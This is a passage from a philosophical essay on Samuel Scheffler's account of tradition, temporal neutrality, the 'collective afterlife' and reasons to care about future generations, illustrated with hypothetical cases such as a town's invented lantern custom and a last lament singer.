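Scheffler writes of "perceived" significance and of how things seem to the café regular, which may suggest that the feeling of continuity is enough. Shoham (2011), in *Rethinking Tradition*, proposes that sociologists stop treating tradition as an entity and define it as a meaning that groups assign to parts of their lives. On that definition, a group could have a tradition whatever its actual history.

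Suppose the people of a town carry lanterns to the river every midsummer and believe the custom is six hundred years old. In fact, an innkeeper started it in 1950 to attract visitors. Someone who carries a lantern today can feel close to the medieval townspeople, and the feeling is as pleasant as it would be if the belief were true.

Many national identities rest on invented customs and selective memory. Dees suggests a useful test of how fragile such an identity is: whether it survives exposure to the truth. He thinks no Roman felt less Roman on realising that Aeneas was fictional. Some of the townspeople might likewise be untroubled by the news about the innkeeper and light their lanterns anyway.

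But the test measures how firmly people are attached to something, and a person can be firmly attached for a bad reason. Scheffler applies a stricter standard when he defends people's wish to have loved ones outlive them. He says there is no clear basis for criticizing them if they make no error of reasoning and "rely on no false belief". The lantern-bearer who takes comfort in medieval company does rely on a false belief. In the 2010 essay, Scheffler also traces participants' reasons to the "actual existence" of their tradition, so an imaginary chain would not give them those reasons.

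If the townspeople's grandparents carried lanterns and taught them to, the townspeople really are heirs of three generations, though they have lost their link to the other five and a half centuries. Their link to the future is as good as anyone's, but it depends partly on hope, because any tradition can die out and its members may never find out.

### Time and attachment in *One Life to Lead*

In *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler (2025) returns to the place of time in human life. He defends an "attachment-sensitive" conception of leading a life, in which people live well by engaging with particular people and projects from their own position in history, rather than by systematically rising above them.

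In much of the book, Scheffler argues with Derek Parfit about temporal neutrality, the idea that the timing of a pleasure or pain doesn't affect its value. Thomas Nagel explains the dispute in his 2026 review for the London Review of Books. Most people would rather have suffered two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. Parfit thought this irrational, since two hours are worse than one. Scheffler answers that people can affect the future but not the past, so it is appropriate to feel differently about them. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) includes another of Scheffler's examples: an author who will write six good books in her life may care how many are still to come.

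People think it right that grief should fade with time, even though the dead person remains dead and so the reason for grieving seems as strong as ever. Scheffler explains that the mourner's reasons to get on with life were there all along, and they gradually prevail.

Nagel sides with Scheffler and calls Parfit's neutrality a "rationalist folly". In *All in good time*, a commentary on the book's second chapter, Martin (2026) also rejects neutrality, but thinks there are more fundamental reasons to do so than those our relationships give us.

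The idea behind the café case reappears in the book. A blog post, Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025), quotes a passage in which people "mark the world with continuities" through patterns of activity, almost exactly as the café regular did in Scheffler's 2010 example. Scheffler now sees a serious problem in "temporal dissonance", his term for living a life that extends over decades while always being confined to the present. Nagel is "not gripped" by this problem because he thinks people's present memories, hopes and regrets already connect them to the rest of their lives. If Nagel is right, the regular has little need of evidence that he persists, and he may simply enjoy being known at the café.

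The passages that Esoteric Revue quotes also connect the book to tradition. Scheffler writes that people's sense of themselves as lasting through time goes together with a sense of belonging to an "ongoing chain of generations". He describes a "notional partnership with our ancestors and descendants", and its loss, in terms close to Burke's. On this view, one of our roles is to pass on knowledge, skills and values, whether we mean to or not.

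Since 2010, Scheffler has widened the chain from a custodial one, made up of people who have undertaken to preserve certain values, to a chain of generations that includes everyone, whatever they believe. Kumar's cosmopolitan could belong to this wider chain without giving anything up. But belonging to it can't give anyone a reason to rest on Saturday rather than Tuesday, as belonging to a particular tradition can.

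## A tradition with no successors: from the essay to the argument about humanity's future

Most of what Scheffler says about custodians assumes that someone will succeed them. Suppose a woman sings laments at funerals in a mountain valley. Her aunt taught her the songs, as earlier singers had taught the aunt. She has spent years training two pupils and writing down unrecorded verses. Then both pupils give up, no one else wants to learn, and she realises that she will be the last singer.

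She still has many of the reasons Scheffler described in 2010. By singing she expresses her loyalty to her aunt, and mourners still rely on the songs to know what to do at a graveside. She remains an heir to the earlier singers, so her life keeps whatever significance it gains from them. But she can no longer expect later people to share her values, and that expectation was supposed to make her death seem less significant.

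Some of her activities suffer more than others. In his 2012 lectures, Scheffler notes that some projects are meant to sustain or enrich a tradition, while others take up options that make sense only within it. Training pupils is the first kind, and she has no reason to prepare lessons when there is nobody to teach. Singing at tomorrow's funeral is the second kind, and the mourners need her as much as ever. Her songbook is in between, since a stranger might find it in a hundred years and learn to sing from it.

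### The doomsday scenario

In the same lectures, published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler describes a case in which even the stranger is gone. He does not believe that people survive their deaths, and he uses "collective afterlife" to mean that other people go on living on earth after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die.

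Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed by the end of humanity, even if they wouldn't be there to see it. Few would try to work out whether the end of torture and genocide made up for the end of love and creativity. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences, and about more than whether events have the best consequences overall. They also want the particular things they value to last, and this conservatism about value underlies his account of tradition.

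Scheffler then asks what people would go on doing. He expects many projects to become less important to people, who would see weaker reasons to pursue them, care less how they went, and believe in them less. These changes correspond to the parts of his account of valuing. Among the projects most at risk are those that can succeed only if a tradition or group survives for a long time. People would know in advance that these projects would fail, so the singer, for example, might put her songbook away.

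The asteroid would also deprive people of what Scheffler calls a "personalized" relation to the future, in which they can take comfort in imagining themselves still at home among those who come later. Friends and family who outlive them can provide this relation, as traditions and nations do, and make the future seem "more like a party one had to leave early".

### Beyond one's own group

Scheffler thinks that the singer cares about more than her valley, and that other people care about more than their own families, faiths or nations. Here he goes beyond the essay on tradition.

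One of Scheffler's examples is cancer research. Doomsday would threaten it because a cure may be a long way off and because the value of a cure lies mostly in sparing large numbers of people over a long period. Neither reason concerns the researcher's own group, so if she lost heart, it would not be because her relatives or her country would miss out on the cure.

Scheffler agrees that it may seem trivial that people stop pursuing a goal once they know they can't reach it. But he finds it remarkable that they pursue goals they expect to be achieved only after their deaths. Researchers, for example, work cheerfully towards a cure they don't expect to live to see, though the disappearance of everyone else would discourage them.

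His other example comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no child has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Everyone now alive can still live out a normal life, so the infertility scenario separates dismay at the end of humanity from horror at the early deaths of loved ones. That horror alone might explain the reaction to the asteroid.

Infertility would end traditions as well as humanity, as Scheffler acknowledges, so the infertility scenario does not neatly separate the two. The last singer is a better test. She already knows that her songs will die with her. If she then learned that no more children would be born, she would have nothing more to lose as a custodian of the songs. The news would surely still be a terrible blow, so she must have cared about the future for some other reason. She may belong to other groups, but it is hard to believe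 that she would feel no dismay at the news if those groups were dying out as well.

### The afterlife conjecture

In James's infertile world, people become listless and lose interest even in immediate pleasures. The government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, in case fertility returns. Scheffler finds much of this plausible and suggests that people may think of a good life as having a place in a continuing chain of generations. But his argument requires only what he calls the "afterlife conjecture": people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them.

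Scheffler considers two other explanations for their despair. One is that they are merely disappointed, having grown up expecting humanity to continue. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. The other is that they fear nobody will look after them in old age. He supposes that robots could provide the care, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

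The novel is weak evidence. In *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023), the philosopher Avram Hiller points out that James attributes some of the social breakdown to people hoarding goods because no younger generation will support them. In Alfonso Cuarón's film version, the fighting continues after a baby is born. Scheffler gives the fiction no special authority and calls his own claims about people's reactions speculation.

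He also allows for exceptions. Relief from severe pain would still matter, and so, probably, would friendship. The singer's work at funerals looks like another exception, because the last generation would go on burying its dead for decades, and the mourners would need consolation at least as much as mourners do now. Her case supports the conjecture about projects that depend on successors, but it doesn't support a general collapse of value.

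A further difficulty is that humanity will die out one day anyway. Scheffler recalls the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The audience laughs because the end is billions of years away, but if it were due soon after the boy's death, he might have a point. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time, but not for ever. He is not sure they have a reason for drawing the line there, and suspects they don't know how to think about billions of years. The singer was in a similar position before her pupils left. She never supposed the songs would last for ever, but she could work on them happily as long as no end was in sight.

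### Three kinds of dependence

A loss of confidence is a psychological fact, and people can lose confidence in things that are perfectly worthwhile. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three theses about how what matters depends on the collective afterlife:

- **Attitudinal:** many things matter to people only, or as much as they do, because people are confident that others will live on.
- **Evaluative:** those things are in fact valuable only if others will live on.
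- **Justificatory:** people are justified in attaching importance to those things only if others will live on.

To show the difference, he imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe that humanity will survive. Suppose someone offered the singer a similar drug that would convince her that a school in the next valley was full of young people learning her songs. After taking it, she would go back to her songbook with enthusiasm. But before taking it, she would think that only real pupils could make the work worthwhile.

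If people would react this way, they already accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, at least tacitly, but the theses could still be false. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, and Scheffler acknowledges that people who lost confidence in their activities might be making a mistake.

He thinks this equally implausible for cancer research and for projects aimed at the survival of a particular tradition or community. Such projects would lose their value because they could no longer achieve their purpose. He is less certain about intellectual work. If a historian facing the end of humanity lost faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he might be wrong, or he might have discovered that the value of the research had always depended more on human history continuing than he realised.

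Susan Wolf was more hopeful in her response to the lectures. As Hiller summarises it, people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives, and this would motivate them to live well. The singer's case suggests that Wolf and Scheffler can both be right about different activities. Encouragement could not make the singer's lessons worthwhile, but she would be wrong to stop comforting mourners because no one would be singing in a hundred years. It is harder to say which view fits the historian, because it is unclear how far his research is for future readers and how far it is worth doing just to understand something.

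### Human beings without our values

The survival of humanity and the survival of what people value usually go together, but either could happen without the other. In a footnote to the first lecture, Scheffler imagines that human beings are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge. If what matters is that someone shares our values and keeps up our traditions, nonhuman persons might do just as well as human ones, and the survival of human beings without our values would not be enough.

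Scheffler answers that shared values and human survival both matter. Most people hope that later generations will share their most important values, but they also want human beings to survive, even though they know that values and cultures will change in ways they cannot foresee and would not always welcome. Nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But Scheffler doubts that they would seem as good as human successors, partly because he doubts that they would give people a personalised relation to the future. He regards these as empirical questions that are extremely hard to answer.

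This last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose the singer could choose between human successors who will find her laments ridiculous and nonhuman ones who will learn them, argue over the correct verses and sing them for their own dead. On Scheffler's account, sharing values with later people is one of the main things that make the future feel less alien, so she would seem to have at least as much in common with the nonhuman successors. She would probably still want human beings to survive, but that can't be only because she expects to feel at home among them.

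### Four reasons to care about later generations

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, offers a fuller account of what else could be at work. He argues that some of people's strongest reasons for caring about the future of humanity come from their existing attachments and their disposition to preserve what they value, and do not depend on a duty to promote the good. He identifies reasons of four kinds, and the singer can illustrate them, if we imagine her before her pupils left:

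- **Interest:** the value of much that she does, such as compiling the songbook, depends on there being people after her.
- **Love:** she is attached to humanity itself, and its end would distress her much as the loss of a person she loved would.
- **Valuation:** she values many things besides her songs, such as friendship, dancing and jokes, and they will all disappear if people do.
- **Reciprocity:** later people depend on her generation for their existence and for decent conditions of life, while her generation depends on them for the value of many of its own activities.

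The reasons of valuation are the closest to "The Normativity of Tradition." In that essay, someone who values a tradition wants it to continue and so has a reason to hand it on. In the argument about humanity's future, valuing almost anything gives a person a reason to want there to be people who can continue it. If the last singer can't save her own tradition, she is left with the reasons of love.

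Basing concern for people who do not yet exist on a conservative disposition is consistent, because conserving a tradition takes new people. The singer is attached only to songs that already exist, but they last only if new people learn them, so her attachment to the past gives her a reason to care who comes next. *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), the University of Oxford's summary of a lecture Scheffler gave while preparing the book, describes how the idea can look "surprising or even paradoxical".

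Attachment to humanity is less straightforward, because it is not obvious what people are attached to. If it were only a biological species, the survival of people who had forgotten every language, art and custom would satisfy them. It seems more likely that people love a species with a particular history, one that has kept up families, music and arguments over thousands of years. This would explain why Scheffler thinks the history of a nonhuman species might make a difference. It would also mean that love of humanity is not directly a concern for each future individual, just as the singer's love of the laments is not directly a concern for each future performance.

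The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that people can reasonably care more about a future humanity they cannot identify than about themselves and their loved ones. Metz appeals mainly to people's attachment to humanity's future, whereas Scheffler, as Metz reads him, relies mainly on the meaning people gain by contributing to it. Metz's account fits the last singer better, since she no longer expects to contribute much to anyone in the distant future but may still care about them.

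Other philosophers appeal to what we owe past generations. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone agreed to bring about human extinction, it would wrong the forebears who gave up their lives, limbs or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. If the same reasoning applied to traditions, the two pupils might wrong the singer's aunt by leaving. That would be hard to reconcile with Scheffler's view that people are free to leave a tradition. Perhaps the difference is that the pupils can honour the aunt's sacrifices in other ways, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to do so.

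### Does humanity's survival matter more than our own?

Scheffler's boldest claim is that, in certain respects, the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He points out that the fact that everyone now alive will die causes no crisis meetings or mass hysteria, whereas people would see an end to births as a catastrophe.

Hiller argues that this comparison is fallacious. People in James's world know both that they will die and that nobody will replace them, and their despair at the two losses together does not show which is worse. Hiller gives the analogy of a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose that having all the fruit is worth 110, having only the apples or only the oranges is worth 100, and having nothing is worth 0. Whichever fruit the traveller loses first, the value falls by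 10, and losing the other then lowers it by 100. The fruit lost second therefore seems ten times as important, even though the two are equally valuable.

Future generations could be like the oranges, and seem so precious only because people have already lost the chance to live indefinitely. To find out which matters more, Hiller says, we would have to ask, for example, whether people would choose an indefinitely long life for everyone now alive if it meant no one else would ever be born. He suspects that many would.

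The singer's case partly supports him. If she and her aunt could sing forever, she would not need pupils to keep the songs being sung. She needs successors partly because she will die, and Scheffler himself introduced traditions as a response to mortality.

But the objection damages only the comparison. Scheffler says in his second lecture that people's ability to find things worthwhile depends more on their confidence that humanity will survive than on any confidence that they themselves will. He does not claim that they care more about humanity's survival in every context. His view can be true of mortal people even if immortal ones would feel differently. Hiller replies that what we would value under other conditions may show what we value most deeply. Perhaps it does, but the singer has to decide what to do with a limited life, and the fact that an immortal singer wouldn't need a songbook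 doesn't make her reasons for making one illusory.

Scheffler also mentions a choice, suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, between dying sooner with humanity long outliving you and reaching a ripe old age with humanity dying when you do. Anyone who picks the earlier death puts humanity's future ahead of some years of their own life. Dying earlier is a smaller sacrifice than giving up an indefinitely long life, so the choice does not answer Hiller's question, but it does require weighing the two goods directly against each other.

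### Can impartial concern do the same work?

Michael Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that people have reason to hope for humanity's survival, but denies that we can learn much from this hope about how they value things. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value, and that we should bring about as much value as possible, could want humanity to continue because more time and more people allow for more good experiences. That person need not be conservative about value or want any personal tie to the future.

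He also doubts that valuing something implies wanting to preserve it. He thinks it is easier to accept that anyone who wants to preserve something must value it. But he argues that an impartial person can accept this too, by taking "preserving" a good thing to mean promoting more of it. On this view, a tradition is only a means of promoting something good, and it doesn't matter when the tradition began or who handed it on.

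Cholbi notes that Scheffler may only have meant that people's reactions are evidence of how they value things. Cholbi is right that the hope for humanity's survival is weak evidence, since people with very different outlooks can share it. The last singer's sadness is better evidence. Suppose that, just as her laments die out, two new choirs start up in the city and give people more good experiences than she ever did. An impartial observer would have no cause for regret, but the singer would be glad about the choirs and still mourn the songs, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making.

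Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to overall well-being, raise a similar challenge. Hiller cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who argued in a 2019 review that Scheffler's reasons, at their best, depart less from classical utilitarianism than he supposes. Her claim gains support if the reason to love humanity, or to want friendship and music to continue, is that these things are good and make people's lives good. Those attachments would then seem to rest on the values a utilitarian starts from.

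Scheffler can reply that believing something valuable is different from valuing it. The singer has reasons to look after her own laments that she doesn't have to look after equally fine songs elsewhere. This reply works well for traditions because there are many of them, and attachment explains why someone looks after one rather than another. It makes less practical difference to humanity, because there is only one. Someone who loves humanity and someone who wants the most well-being will usually agree that it should survive. They would disagree about replacing humanity with the nonhuman persons in Scheffler's footnote. If those persons were just as happy and numerous as human beings would have been, a utilitarian should not mind the replacement, but someone who loved humanity would.

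The two approaches also differ over what counts as a good enough future. Cholbi observes that few people would want later generations to sustain their values no matter how badly those generations lived. If their lives would be barely worth living, he argues, that ought to play some role in deciding whether to bring them into existence, so people have to weigh consequences. Scheffler's view can accommodate this. He says people have reason to want a chain of generations living in conditions that allow them to flourish, and wanting that for those one cares about does not require adding up well-being across all possible futures.

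More recent arguments for preventing extinction appeal to what humanity has yet to do. Jonathan Knutzen argues that further cultural developments could make human history more meaningful as a whole, and that early extinction would be bad because it would prevent them. Masny (2025) replies in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if a history is meaningful in the way a life is, the resulting reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from Knutzen's. Both focus on the meaning of humanity's history, whereas Scheffler starts from what particular people already value.

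None of these reasons guarantees that anyone will act. Hiller argues that people care less about later generations than Scheffler believes, citing climate change and a large body of economic research on how heavily people discount the future. He allows that surveys and spending may miss people's deeper values. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) also recognises that people lack motivation to deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. He presents their varied reasons for caring about their successors as supplementing moral motives. For example, the singer may be unmoved by a duty to maximise the well-being of people in 2300 but still do a good deal to make sure that some of them can sing.
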